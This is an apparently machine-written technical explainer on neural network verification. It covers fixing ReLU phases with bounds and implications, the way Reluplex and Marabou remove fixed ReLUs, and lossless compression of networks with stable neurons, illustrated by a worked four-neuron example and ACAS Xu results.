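# Fixing ReLU phases and deducing implications between neurons in neural network verification

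## Stable and unstable ReLUs in a verification query

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in some set, or finding an input on which it breaks the rule. Testing can find such an input, but it cannot prove that none exists, since the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. Verification was first proposed in 2001 for simple networks with one hidden layer, according to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020). Verifying larger networks became feasible only around 2017, when researchers began to exploit the shape of a very common component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU).

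A ReLU is the function max(0, x). Each neuron in the networks considered here multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights and adds them up with a constant. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation, and the neuron applies a ReLU to it. The ReLU's phase is active if it outputs the pre-activation unchanged and inactive if it outputs zero.

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the outputs should have. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) took its queries from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype's 45 small networks take the position and speed of a nearby aircraft as input and score five possible advisories. One of the properties was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. For an image classifier, the allowed inputs might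 be all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount, and the property might be that the predicted class stays the same.

A verifier searches for an allowed input that violates the property. It answers SAT (satisfiable) if such an input exists and UNSAT if none does, in which case the property holds. A SAT answer does not always mean that the network is faulty. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, and the answer was SAT for 35 networks. These networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, and the behaviour was judged acceptable.

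Bunel and colleagues put all such queries into one form. They append layers to the network so that it has a single output, which is positive exactly when the property holds. Answering the query then means finding the sign of the smallest value this output can take.

### Why phases make the problem hard

Without ReLUs, a network would be a chain of weighted sums, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum, and we could answer the query with a linear program. A linear program optimizes a linear objective subject to linear inequalities, and can be solved in polynomial time. ReLUs rule out this approach because max(0, x) has a kink at zero, so it isn't linear.

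On either side of the kink, though, a ReLU is linear. A phase pattern assigns a phase to every ReLU in the network. Under a fixed pattern, each neuron's output is either its pre-activation or zero, so the whole network is linear. The pattern also requires the pre-activation to be at least zero for each active ReLU and at most zero for each inactive one, and these conditions are linear too. Checking whether any input produces the pattern and violates the property is therefore a single linear program, as Ehlers (2017) explains in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*.

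Checking every pattern is impractical because n ReLUs with two choices each have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every query. Practical verifiers are still usable because most patterns never need their own linear program.

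Many ReLUs have only one possible phase within a given query. Before searching, a verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation that provably hold for all allowed inputs. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases it is called stable, or fixed. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable. Only unstable ReLUs multiply the number of activation patterns, so the n in 2ⁿ should count only those.

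Papers differ on whether a neuron with l = 0 counts as active. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) counts it as active. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines active by l > 0, although its theorem about fixing phases accepts l = 0. Either convention is mathematically valid, since both branches of the ReLU give zero at zero. Counting l = 0 as active fixes the phase of more neurons, and the example below follows this convention.

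### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network is adapted from one by Botoeva and colleagues, with a narrower range for one input and an added output. The inputs are x₁ in [0.1, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Neurons a and b take the inputs, and neurons c and d take the outputs of a and b. The network returns y = ReLU(c) + ReLU(d). Each neuron's letter also stands for its pre-activation.

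| Neuron | Pre-activation | Interval bounds | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x₁ + x₂ | [−0.9, 2] | unstable |
| b | x₂ − x₁ | [−2, 0.9] | unstable |
| c | ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) | [−0.9, 2] | unstable |
| d | ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) | [0, 2.9] | stable, active |

These bounds come from interval arithmetic, which adds the worst cases of the individual terms and needs the least computation of any bounding method. The smallest value of a is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and the largest is 1 + 1 = 2. After the ReLU, a contributes a value in [0, 2] and b a value in [0, 0.9], so c lies between 0 − 0.9 and 2 − 0, and d between 0 and 2.9. The same arithmetic puts y in [0, 4.9]. Since d is active on every input, only three ReLUs are unstable, which leaves 2³ = 8 patterns instead of 16.

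The bounds on a and b are exact. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that this always holds in the first layer, where the inputs vary independently. The lower bound of −0.9 on c, in the second layer, is not exact, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that a and b share their inputs. For c to reach −0.9, ReLU(a) would have to be 0 while ReLU(b) is 0.9, but b reaches 0.9 only at x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 1, where a is 1.1. In fact, c is never negative. Whether a ReLU counts as unstable therefore depends on the bounds proven so far, and better bounds can make an unstable ReLU stable without any change to the network.

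Several methods give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic but need more computation. Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves some of the dependencies between neurons that intervals lose. Tjeng and colleagues run interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for neurons that are still unstable. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens bounds during the search, using the constraints that the search has added.

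### Splitting, and branch and bound

Suppose the property is that y always stays below 4.5. The interval bound of 4.9 neither proves nor refutes this. A verifier that stopped here would have to answer "unknown" and is called incomplete. A complete verifier continues until it reaches SAT or UNSAT, given enough time.

Verifiers usually proceed by splitting on an unstable ReLU, which divides the query into one subproblem where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. Every input belongs to at least one of the two, so proving the property for both subproblems proves it for the whole query. Branch and bound alternates between splitting and recomputing bounds, and drops any subproblem whose bounds already prove the property or whose assumed phases contradict each other.

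Suppose the search on the small network splits on b first. If b is inactive, ReLU(b) is 0, so c and d both lie in [0, 2] and y is at most 4, which settles this half without a split on a. If b is active, plain interval bounds only show that y is at most 4.9, so the search splits on a. An active b requires x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 0.1 and an inactive a requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. No input satisfies both, so this subproblem is empty. If a and b are both active, c equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₂ − x₁) = 2x₁, which is at least 0.2. Splitting on c therefore gives an empty inactive half and an active half in which y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is again at most 4. The search returns UNSAT after four subproblems, while enumerating every activation pattern would have taken eight linear programs.

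On real networks the savings are far larger, but verification still takes considerable computation. For the slowest ACAS Xu property, Katz and colleagues needed a total of 1,522,384 splits to prove it on 41 networks, and they ran out of time on four more. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47, while each network has 300 ReLUs.

A verifier can also split the input set, for example by cutting the range of x₁ in half. Botoeva and colleagues found this very effective for ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, but of little use for images with hundreds of inputs. From here on, "split" refers to splitting ReLUs.

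### How a solver writes a phase down

Many verifiers hand the query to a general-purpose solver, which needs the phases in its own language. One such language is the mixed-integer linear program, or MILP: a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Let p be a neuron's pre-activation with bounds l and u, let z be its output, and let δ be a 0/1 variable that is 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Four inequalities then reproduce the ReLU exactly:

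- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ p
- z ≤ u·δ
- z ≤ p − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the last line becomes z ≤ p, which together with z ≥ p gives z = p. When δ = 0, the third line becomes z ≤ 0, which together with z ≥ 0 gives z = 0. In each case the other upper bound is redundant. This is called the "big-M" encoding because older versions used one large constant M in place of both −l and u.

MILP solvers are themselves branch-and-bound programs. They begin by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and then force the δ variables to 0 or 1 one at a time. The relaxed program allows outputs that the real neuron cannot produce. For neuron a, with l = −0.9 and u = 2, the true output is 0 when the pre-activation is 0, but setting δ to about 0.31 allows an output of 0.62. With M = 2 in place of both bounds, the output could be as high as 1. Tighter bounds therefore reduce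 the error of each unstable neuron, and they also make some unstable neurons stable. As Tjeng and colleagues note, a stable neuron needs no 0/1 variable, because the solver can use z = p or z = 0 directly.

The other common language is Boolean logic. A SAT solver looks for true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several statements to hold. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a SAT solver with a procedure for reasoning about, here, real numbers. The SAT part proposes phases, and the arithmetic part checks whether any input can produce them. Ehlers gives each ReLU two Boolean variables, one per phase, with clauses that make exactly one of them true. NeuralSAT, the solver described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), uses a single variable for each neuron's activation status.

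In this form, an implication between two neurons becomes a short clause. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, write "phase r forces phase r′" as "not r, or r′". In the small network, an inactive b forces c to be active, so the clause is "b is active or c is active".

### Three ways to settle a phase

A verifier avoids a split each time it fixes a ReLU's phase by other means. The systems in the following sections do this in three ways, all of which the small network can illustrate.

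The bounds alone are enough to determine the phase of d. Its lower bound is 0 on the whole input set, so it is active in every subproblem of the search, and a verifier can permanently replace its ReLU with the identity.

Another neuron's phase can fix the phase of c. If b is inactive, then c = ReLU(a) ≥ 0, so c is active. A proof that one phase forces another is an implication; Botoeva and colleagues, who built their verifier Venus around the idea, call it a dependency. An implication saves no work until the search makes b inactive, but it may still be worth finding in advance because it rules out every pattern that combines an inactive b with a strictly negative c, anywhere in the search.

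Testing both phases of b shows that c is always active. If b is inactive, c is at least 0, and if b is active, c = 2x₁ is at least 0.2. Davis and colleagues state the general rule that when a neuron's bounds are computed under each phase of another neuron, the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds hold for the whole query. This takes two extra bound computations for each neuron tested, and it also needs sufficiently tight bounds. Plain intervals are too loose here because they still allow c to be negative when b is active. Showing that x₂ cancels requires the linear expressions for a and b.

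## Reluplex and Marabou: fixing a ReLU and removing it

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for the ACAS Xu networks, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex works on a set of linear equations called the tableau, and stores a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for every variable. It changes the values until all of them lie within their bounds, or until it finds an equation that no values within the bounds can satisfy.

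A ReLU isn't a linear equation, so it can't be a row of the tableau. Katz and colleagues therefore give each ReLU two variables. The backward variable is the pre-activation and appears in the equation connecting the neuron to the previous layer. The forward variable is the output and appears in the equations of the next layer. No equation joins the two, so the solver keeps a separate list of pairs that must satisfy forward = max(0, backward) in the final solution.

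For the small network from the previous section, let a, b, c and d stand for the backward variables, as before, and A, B, C and D for the forward variables. The tableau then contains:

- a = x₁ + x₂
- b = x₂ − x₁
- c = A − B
- d = A + B
- y = C + D

Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and then repairs violated bounds and ReLU pairs. It first moves values inside their bounds, even if this breaks some ReLU pairs. It then corrects a broken pair by changing one of its two variables, which may push other values out of bounds again. Many pairs can be satisfied this way without fixing their phases. Katz and colleagues split on a pair only after the solver had repaired it five times, a threshold they chose by experiment.

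Between splits, then, the solver relaxes ReLUs of unknown phase. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows that Reluplex is a form of branch and bound, and that its linear part only requires the output of such a ReLU to be at least 0, at least the pre-activation and at most the upper bound u. For neuron a, whose upper bound is 2, this allows an output of 2 at a pre-activation of 0, compared with 0.62 under the relaxed MILP encoding. Fixing the phase removes this error completely, so Reluplex benefits a lot from each ReLU it can fix.

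### How a bound settles a pair

At any moment, the tableau expresses some variables as weighted sums of the others. Each of these equations also gives bounds. If x = Σ tⱼxⱼ, the smallest value x can take is at least

l(x) = Σ tⱼ·l(xⱼ) over the positive tⱼ + Σ tⱼ·u(xⱼ) over the negative tⱼ.

If the lower bound computed from an equation is higher than the recorded one, the solver replaces the recorded bound. Likewise, it replaces a recorded upper bound when the computed one is lower. This is the same interval arithmetic as before, except that the equations need not run from the inputs towards the output. Simplex repeatedly solves them for different variables, an operation called pivoting, so bounds can also propagate backwards from the property into the hidden layers.

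A ReLU is active in every remaining solution if the lower bound of either its backward or its forward variable is strictly positive. It is inactive if the upper bound of its backward variable is strictly negative. In both cases the solver fixes the ReLU's phase without a split. Neuron d in the small network has a lower bound of exactly 0, so it doesn't meet the strict condition for being active. Reluplex still doesn't split on it, because it only splits on a ReLU whose bounds lie strictly on both sides of zero.

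The condition on the forward variable may look redundant, but it is what makes backward reasoning useful. Take the property that y stays below 4.5. Reluplex looks for a violating input, so it adds the bound y ≥ 4.5 to the ones in the earlier table. The following deductions are then available:

1. C = y − D, and D is at most 2.9, so C is at least 1.6 and c is active. In the same way D = y − C is at least 2.5, so d is active.
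2. Since d is active, d = D ≥ 2.5. From A = d − B and B ≤ 0.9 it follows that A is at least 1.6, so a is active. From B = d − A and A ≤ 2 it follows that B is at least 0.5, so b is active.
3. Since c is active, c = C ≥ 1.6. Then A = c + B is at least 2.1, but the upper bound of A is 2.

No value of A satisfies both bounds, so the solver returns UNSAT without splitting. The search in the previous section needed four subproblems for the same query because it computed interval bounds only forward from the inputs.

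Computing all these bounds takes time, and ordinary simplex implementations do it sparingly. Katz and colleagues judged that it was worth the time because it let them fix ReLUs. Their implementation tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and went through all the equations once every few thousand pivots.

Reluplex fixes phases using bounds computed in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can lead it to fix the wrong phase. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau from the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They also describe a deliberate shortcut. If a backward variable's lower bound is only slightly below zero, the solver can raise the bound to zero and treat the ReLU as active. A violating input found this way is genuine,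 but an UNSAT result no longer proves that none exists, because the shortcut may have excluded violating inputs.

### Removing a fixed ReLU

Katz and colleagues' formal rules keep every ReLU pair in the list from start to finish, and their correctness proof relies on this. When they speak of "eliminating" a ReLU, its pair is fixed and never needs a split, but it stays in the list.

Bounds alone don't turn an active pair into a linear constraint, either. If a and A both lie between 0 and 2, the values a = 1 and A = 2 satisfy every bound but violate the ReLU constraint. Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, restate the Reluplex rules so that when the solver assumes a ReLU is active, it also adds the equation forward = backward.

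Once that equation holds, the solver can replace A with a everywhere, and then replace a with x₁ + x₂. If a ReLU is inactive, its forward variable is 0 and every term containing it vanishes. In matrix form, the neuron's column disappears from the next layer's weight matrix. If the neuron is inactive on all allowed inputs, the solver can also drop the equation for its pre-activation, since nothing else depends on it. If the neuron is inactive only because of a split, the solver has to keep that equation, because the assumption that the pre-activation is at most zero restricts which inputs the subproblem covers.

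When all the ReLUs between two layers are fixed, the layers merge. Suppose the first computes W₁x + v₁ and the second multiplies the result by W₂ and adds v₂. With every ReLU in between active, the two together compute W₃x + v₃, where

W₃ = W₂W₁ and v₃ = W₂v₁ + v₂.

If some of the ReLUs are inactive, we first delete their columns from W₂ and their rows from W₁ and v₁. Amir and colleagues give this formula for a different case, where one weighted-sum layer follows another with no ReLU between them. This happens often in binarized networks, whose neurons output only −1 or 1. The team added the merging step to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, and tested it on 500 queries about a binarized network that reads handwritten digits. Marabou solved 458 queries with merging and 436 without, and merging also made it considerably faster. Merging therefore saves work for a simplex-based solver, although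 the merged layers in this test had no ReLUs to fix.

Usually only some ReLUs in a layer are fixed, and then the layers can't merge completely. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) give an example of this case in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, where a layer of five ReLUs feeds two outputs. One ReLU is always inactive, three are always active and one is unstable. They delete the inactive one. The three active ones contribute x₁ − x₂ + 1 to the first output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the second, so these sums could be computed directly from the inputs.

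Such a shortcut past the ReLU layer would change the architecture, and Zhong and colleagues want a plain chain of layers that most verifiers can read. They instead add two neurons that carry the sums through the ReLU layer. A ReLU passes on a sum unchanged only if the sum is never negative, and x₁ − x₂ + 1 can fall to −1 when both inputs range from −1 to 1, so they add 1 to it before the ReLU and subtract 1 afterwards. This construction reduces five ReLUs to three, only one of which is unstable.

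The number of new neurons equals the size n of the following layer. If m ReLUs remain after the inactive ones are removed, and k of them are active, the layer ends up with m − k + n neurons, so the step shrinks it only if k is larger than n. The procedure therefore runs backwards from the last hidden layer, which feeds perhaps ten outputs. By the time it reaches an earlier layer, the layer after it is already small.

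### The running network with two ReLUs fixed

In the small network, d is active on every input. Suppose that a verifier has also proven c active on every input, for instance by testing both phases of b. Then C = c and D = d, and the output becomes

y = (A − B) + (A + B) = 2A = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Multiplying the matrices gives the same result. The output weights (1, 1) times the second layer's weights, with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), are (2, 0). The 0 is B's weight, so neuron b no longer affects y and the verifier can delete it, although its phase is not fixed. Of the three unstable ReLUs, only a is left. The verifier doesn't have to split on it, because interval arithmetic on the new formula puts y between 0 and 4, which proves that y stays below 4.5.

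Trained weights almost never cancel to exactly zero, so a verifier can't expect unstable ReLUs to vanish as b does here. Partial cancellation is more realistic. Before the merge, interval arithmetic added the worst case of C to the worst case of D and got 4.9, although no input produces both. The merged formula contains each remaining neuron once, so the conflicting contributions of B combine into a single coefficient, which improves the bounds.

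### Which removals the solver must undo

A split can only narrow the set of inputs under consideration, so a bound that holds for all the allowed inputs also holds in every subproblem. A verifier that uses such a bound to remove a ReLU never has to put the ReLU back. Zhong and colleagues therefore build every subproblem of the search on the smaller network, which reduces the work for each one.

Removing stable ReLUs made α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs branch and bound on graphics processors, 1.52 times faster on average over 12 image classifiers. It also proved 11 more properties within its limit of 300 seconds. The speedup was 1.12 on the network with the smallest reduction in ReLUs and 2.52 on the largest network, where about one fortieth of the ReLUs remained. The speedup is far smaller than the reduction, probably because a verifier never splits on stable ReLUs anyway. Removing them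 makes each bound computation faster but doesn't in itself make the search tree smaller.

Other phases are fixed only under a split. If b is active in the small network, then b ≥ 0. The equation for b gives x₂ = b + x₁, so a = b + 2x₁, which is at least 0.2. So a is active, and with a and b both active, c is active too, as the earlier search found. This single split fixes every ReLU in this half of the search, so the solver can replace them all with linear equations.

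The equation A = a is wrong in the other half, where b is inactive. For example, at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = −1, b is −1.1 and a is −0.9, so A is 0, but a solver that kept A = a would compute −0.9. Before it searches the inactive half, the solver has to restore a's old bounds, a's ReLU and every other equation that it simplified by assuming b was active.

Reluplex backtracks when some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. Often it can undo more than one split. Katz and colleagues give the example of a contradiction that appears after eight nested splits but was caused by the fifth. The solver can then undo the eighth, seventh and sixth splits at once, since no choice of phases for those three ReLUs would remove the contradiction. In SAT solving, this is called conflict analysis.

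The deductions from y ≥ 4.5 depend on no split, so the solver can keep them for the whole query. But they are guaranteed only for inputs that violate the property. For example, b is inactive at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. A network simplified with these deductions would therefore differ from the original on some allowed inputs. Zhong and colleagues want exact agreement, so they detect stable ReLUs only with bounds that ignore the property, the splits and any cuts. They use CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation, and rule out its extension β-CROWN because it takes account of splits. Under a split that forces a pre-activation to be at most zero, β-CROWN would classify the ReLU as inactive on every input.

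### Marabou's preprocessing

Marabou appeared in 2019 as a rewrite of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which preprocesses every query before the search begins. The preprocessor repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints, and when the bounds leave a ReLU only one phase, it replaces the ReLU with a linear constraint. It then merges variables it has found to be equal and eliminates those it has found to be constant. This merges the forward and backward variables of an active ReLU and eliminates the forward variable of an inactive one, which is always 0.

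This process renumbers the variables, so Marabou keeps a map from the old indices to the new ones. The solver needs this map to report a violating input in terms of the original network.

The first version of Marabou already had the bound propagation pass, but the pass could be slow enough to hold up the whole query. Wu and colleagues report that a better data structure has made it about 60 times faster. This figure measures running time, not how many ReLUs the pass removes.

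In another preprocessing step, Marabou 2.0 adds the equations needed to split the ReLUs that remain unstable. In Reluplex as Amir and colleagues restate it, an active split adds an equation, which forces the simplex engine to recompute its tableau from scratch. Wu and colleagues explain how to add the equations in advance for the maximum of two variables, and a ReLU is the maximum of its pre-activation and 0. For a ReLU with backward variable p and forward variable f, the preprocessor introduces a new variable s = f − p and requires s ≥ 0 and f ≥ 0. To assume the active phase, the solver sets the upper bound of s to 0, which forces f = p. To assume the inactive phase, it sets the upper bound of f to 0. Each half of a split therefore changes only one bound, and backtracking restores the old value.

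Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the simplex engine's running time. It also saved a lot of memory, because Marabou no longer stores a copy of the whole tableau at each split. It still stores the bounds and the phase of each ReLU (active, inactive or not yet fixed), in data structures that return to their earlier state when the search backtracks.

Marabou also fixes ReLUs during the search. By default, at each new search state, it runs linear bound propagation over the whole network using the latest bounds and passes any tighter bounds to the solver. The phases it finds this way hold only while the splits above them in the search tree remain in place, so the solver keeps those ReLUs, whereas the preprocessor can delete a ReLU permanently.

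Marabou 2.0 also has an optional mode that guards against wrong bounds by producing, with each UNSAT answer, a proof that a separate checker can verify. The proof records the splits and the bounds that the solver derived from the ReLUs, with a justification for each bound. In 2024, this mode did not yet work with some of Marabou's features, including parallel solving.

### How many ReLUs Reluplex had to split on

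Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three, each within about a second, and Katz and colleagues found from its logs that it timed out whenever it had to split. However, they put Gurobi at a disadvantage by giving it the loose big-M encoding, with the same very large constant for every ReLU.

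Reluplex reports that, in checks of ten safety properties, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often eliminated all the others. On a network with 300 ReLUs, this would mean about 30 splits along one path of the search, with bounds fixing the other 270 ReLUs.

They don't report how many ReLUs the bounds fixed, so the 10% is an observation that no table supports. The closest check is the "Stack" column, which gives the greatest depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks. A solver never splits twice on the same ReLU along one path, so the depth is also the number of ReLUs split on that path. The table below adds the depth as a share of the 300 ReLUs.

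| Property | Networks | Answer | Total splits | Greatest depth (average) | Share of ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, slow aircraft; "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 41 | UNSAT | 1,522,384 | 47 | 16% |
| 2: same situation; "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 1 | UNSAT | 88,388 | 55 | 18% |
| 2: same property, other networks | 35 | SAT | 284,515 | 44 | 15% |
| 3: aircraft ahead and approaching; no "clear of conflict" | 42 | UNSAT | 52,080 | 22 | 7% |
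| 4: aircraft ahead, moving away more slowly; no "clear of conflict" | 42 | UNSAT | 23,940 | 21 | 7% |
| 5: aircraft near, from the left; "strong right" | 1 | UNSAT | 58,914 | 46 | 15% |
| 6: aircraft far enough away; "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 548,496 | 50 | 17% |
| 8: large vertical separation after "weak left"; "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | SAT | 116,697 | 69 | 23% |
| 9: aircraft nearby after "weak right"; "strong left" | 1 | UNSAT | 227,002 | 48 | 16% |
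| 10: aircraft far away; "clear of conflict" | 1 | UNSAT | 88,520 | 49 | 16% |

Only properties 3 and 4 stay below 30 splits, though they account for 84 of the 166 solved runs. The other rows lie between 44 and 69. These depths don't refute the remark, because the column records only the deepest path in each search and most paths may have been much shorter. They don't confirm it either, because a path can end while many ReLUs are still unstable, either when two bounds contradict each other or when the solver finds a violating input. The column does show that Reluplex never came near to splitting on all 300 ReLUs in any search it finished. The totals support this. Property 1 took about 37,000 splits per network, whereas a complete tree of depth 47 would have about 10¹⁴ leaves.

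The column also omits the five hardest cases, which timed out. Four were on property 1 and one was on property 7, which was tested on only one network. Property 7 states that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. It covers almost the full range of distances, angles and speeds, and the Reluplex paper attributes the timeout to this large input set and the particular network.

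Their robustness tests also suggest that the size of the input set matters. They tested whether the advisory could change if each input moved by at most δ from a given point. At one of the five points the answer was UNSAT for every δ they tried, and the proof took 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1, 1,331 seconds for δ = 0.05 and 6 seconds for δ = 0.01. Smaller input sets give tighter bounds, which fix more ReLUs before the first split, and this would explain why the time fell so steeply. But Katz and colleagues published only the times for these queries, so we can't tell how many ReLUs were stable at each δ.

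## Shrinking a network whose ReLUs are fixed on every input

Marabou's preprocessor simplifies a network for one query, and the next query starts again from the original. If we instead prove that a ReLU has the same phase on every input the network could receive, we can remove that ReLU permanently. The smaller network can then replace the original, both on the device that runs it and in all later queries.

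*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) defines exactly when one network can replace another. The two must be locally equivalent on a domain D, meaning that they compute the same output for every input in D. For MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, D is [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴, which contains every possible image of that size, including pure noise.

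Local equivalence is much stronger than equal accuracy on a test set. Any query whose inputs are all in D has the same answer for both networks, and the same inputs violate the property. Outside D, for example at negative pixel values, the networks may disagree. The equality assumes exact arithmetic, so on a real machine the outputs can differ by rounding errors.

### Deleting neurons that are always inactive

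Deleting an inactive neuron is simple, as the previous section showed. The hard part is proving that it is inactive on all of D. Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, used Marabou for this on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Their tool, NNSimplify, works in three steps:

1. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and crosses off every neuron that outputs a non-zero value at least once. The neurons left over are candidates for removal.
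2. For each candidate, it builds a shorter network that ends at that neuron and has Marabou search for an input that makes the output positive. Later layers can't affect the neuron, so it leaves them out. If the answer is UNSAT, the neuron is always inactive.
3. It deletes these neurons, and then any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections.

The random inputs left 1,069 candidates among the 13,500 hidden neurons. Marabou returned UNSAT for 535 of them and SAT for 15, and reached the four-hour limit per query on the other 519. NNSimplify therefore removed 4% of the neurons on average. Most networks lost between 11 and 15 of their 300 neurons, and one lost 29.

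Even a verifier that returned UNSAT on all 519 unfinished queries would have raised the share to only 7.8%, because every neuron outside the candidate list was active on some random input.

The proof has a small gap. Marabou couldn't express "the output is not zero", so Gokulanathan and colleagues set the query to "the output is at least 0.01". UNSAT then proves only that the output stays below 0.01, so the method would mistakenly delete a neuron that sometimes outputs 0.005. This probably didn't matter in practice. When they varied the threshold on one network, they removed almost the same neurons each time, and the few differences came from timeouts.

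### Absorbing neurons that are always active

NNSimplify leaves always-active neurons alone. LEO, the algorithm of Serra and colleagues, handles both always-active and always-inactive neurons. It goes through the network layer by layer and uses the MILP encoding of the ReLUs to find the largest and smallest pre-activation each neuron can reach on D. It then fixes phases by the signs of these bounds, as usual, except that a bound of exactly zero doesn't count. When checking whether a neuron is always inactive, LEO interrupts the solver as soon as it has either a negative upper bound, which proves that it is, or an input with a positive pre-activation, which proves that it isn't.

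An always-active neuron still passes information on, so LEO can't simply delete it. But without its ReLU it is only a weighted sum, and if other active neurons in the same layer already supply the ingredients of that sum, it is redundant. Suppose neuron i has weights wᵢ and constant vᵢ, and its weights are a combination of those of other always-active neurons in the layer:

wᵢ = Σ αₖwₖ.

Its output is then hᵢ = Σ αₖhₖ + (vᵢ − Σ αₖvₖ). LEO substitutes this into each neuron j of the next layer. If j gave hᵢ the weight wⱼᵢ, LEO adds αₖwⱼᵢ to the weight j gives each hₖ and wⱼᵢ(vᵢ − Σ αₖvₖ) to j's constant. It then deletes neuron i.

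The small network needs two changes to illustrate this. Its neurons c and d can reach exactly 0, which fails LEO's strict test, so let us add 0.1 to each. Let us also add a third neuron to their layer:

- c = A − B + 0.1
- d = A + B + 0.1
- e = 3A + B + 1

The ReLUs of c, d and e are always active, so C = c, D = d and E = e. The weights of e, (3, 1), equal the weights of c plus twice those of d, (1, −1) + 2·(1, 1), so e = c + 2d + 0.7. If the output is y = C + D + E, the network can compute it as y = 2C + 3D + 0.7 without e.

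Unlike Zhong and colleagues' reduction, LEO adds no neurons to carry the sums, but it can merge only neurons whose weight vectors are linearly dependent. If the previous layer has m neurons, at most m weight vectors can be independent, so a merge is guaranteed only when the layer has more than m active neurons. With m or fewer, trained weight vectors are almost never exactly dependent.

If every neuron left in a layer is always active, LEO merges the whole layer into the next one, as in the previous section. If every neuron in a layer is always inactive, the network computes a constant on D, and LEO discards all the hidden layers. Serra and colleagues expected neither case to occur in practice unless D was very small.

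They tested LEO on MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of equal width, training 31 networks for each setting. The settings differed in ℓ1 regularisation, which pushes weights towards zero by adding a constant times the sum of their absolute values to the training loss. The table leaves out the networks trained without ℓ1 regularisation, because LEO found no stable neuron in any of them. The share of always-active neurons is calculated from their counts per layer.

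| Neurons per layer | ℓ1 constant | Accuracy (without ℓ1) | Always inactive, removed | Always active, kept | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0002 | 97.24% (96.68%) | 8% | 2% | 29 s |
| 25 | 0.001 | 95.76% (96.68%) | 22% | 20% | 28 s |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 97.81% (97.62%) | 15% | 12% | 106 s |
| 50 | 0.001 | 96.05% (97.62%) | 29% | 40% | 103 s |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.14% (98.00%) | 15% | 15% | 456 s |
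| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.14% (98.00%) | 31% | 47% | 421 s |

The smaller constants improved accuracy and also made some neurons removable. The larger ones lowered accuracy by about 1 to 1.5 points. LEO never merged a pair of active neurons in these tests, probably because their weight vectors did not have to be linearly dependent. At the strongest setting for width 100, the second layer had about 58 always-active neurons on average, while about 63 neurons remained in the first layer.

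Regularisation has such a large effect because it shrinks a neuron's weights relative to its constant term. Suppose a first-layer neuron has constant β, its positive weights sum to P, and its negative weights sum to −N. Over [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴, its pre-activation ranges exactly from β − N to β + P. The neuron is always inactive only if β ≤ −P and always active only if β ≥ N, so the constant has to be at least as large in magnitude as hundreds of weights combined. Serra and colleagues found that ℓ1 regularisation makes a neuron's weights orders of magnitude smaller than its constant.

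### One search for all neurons

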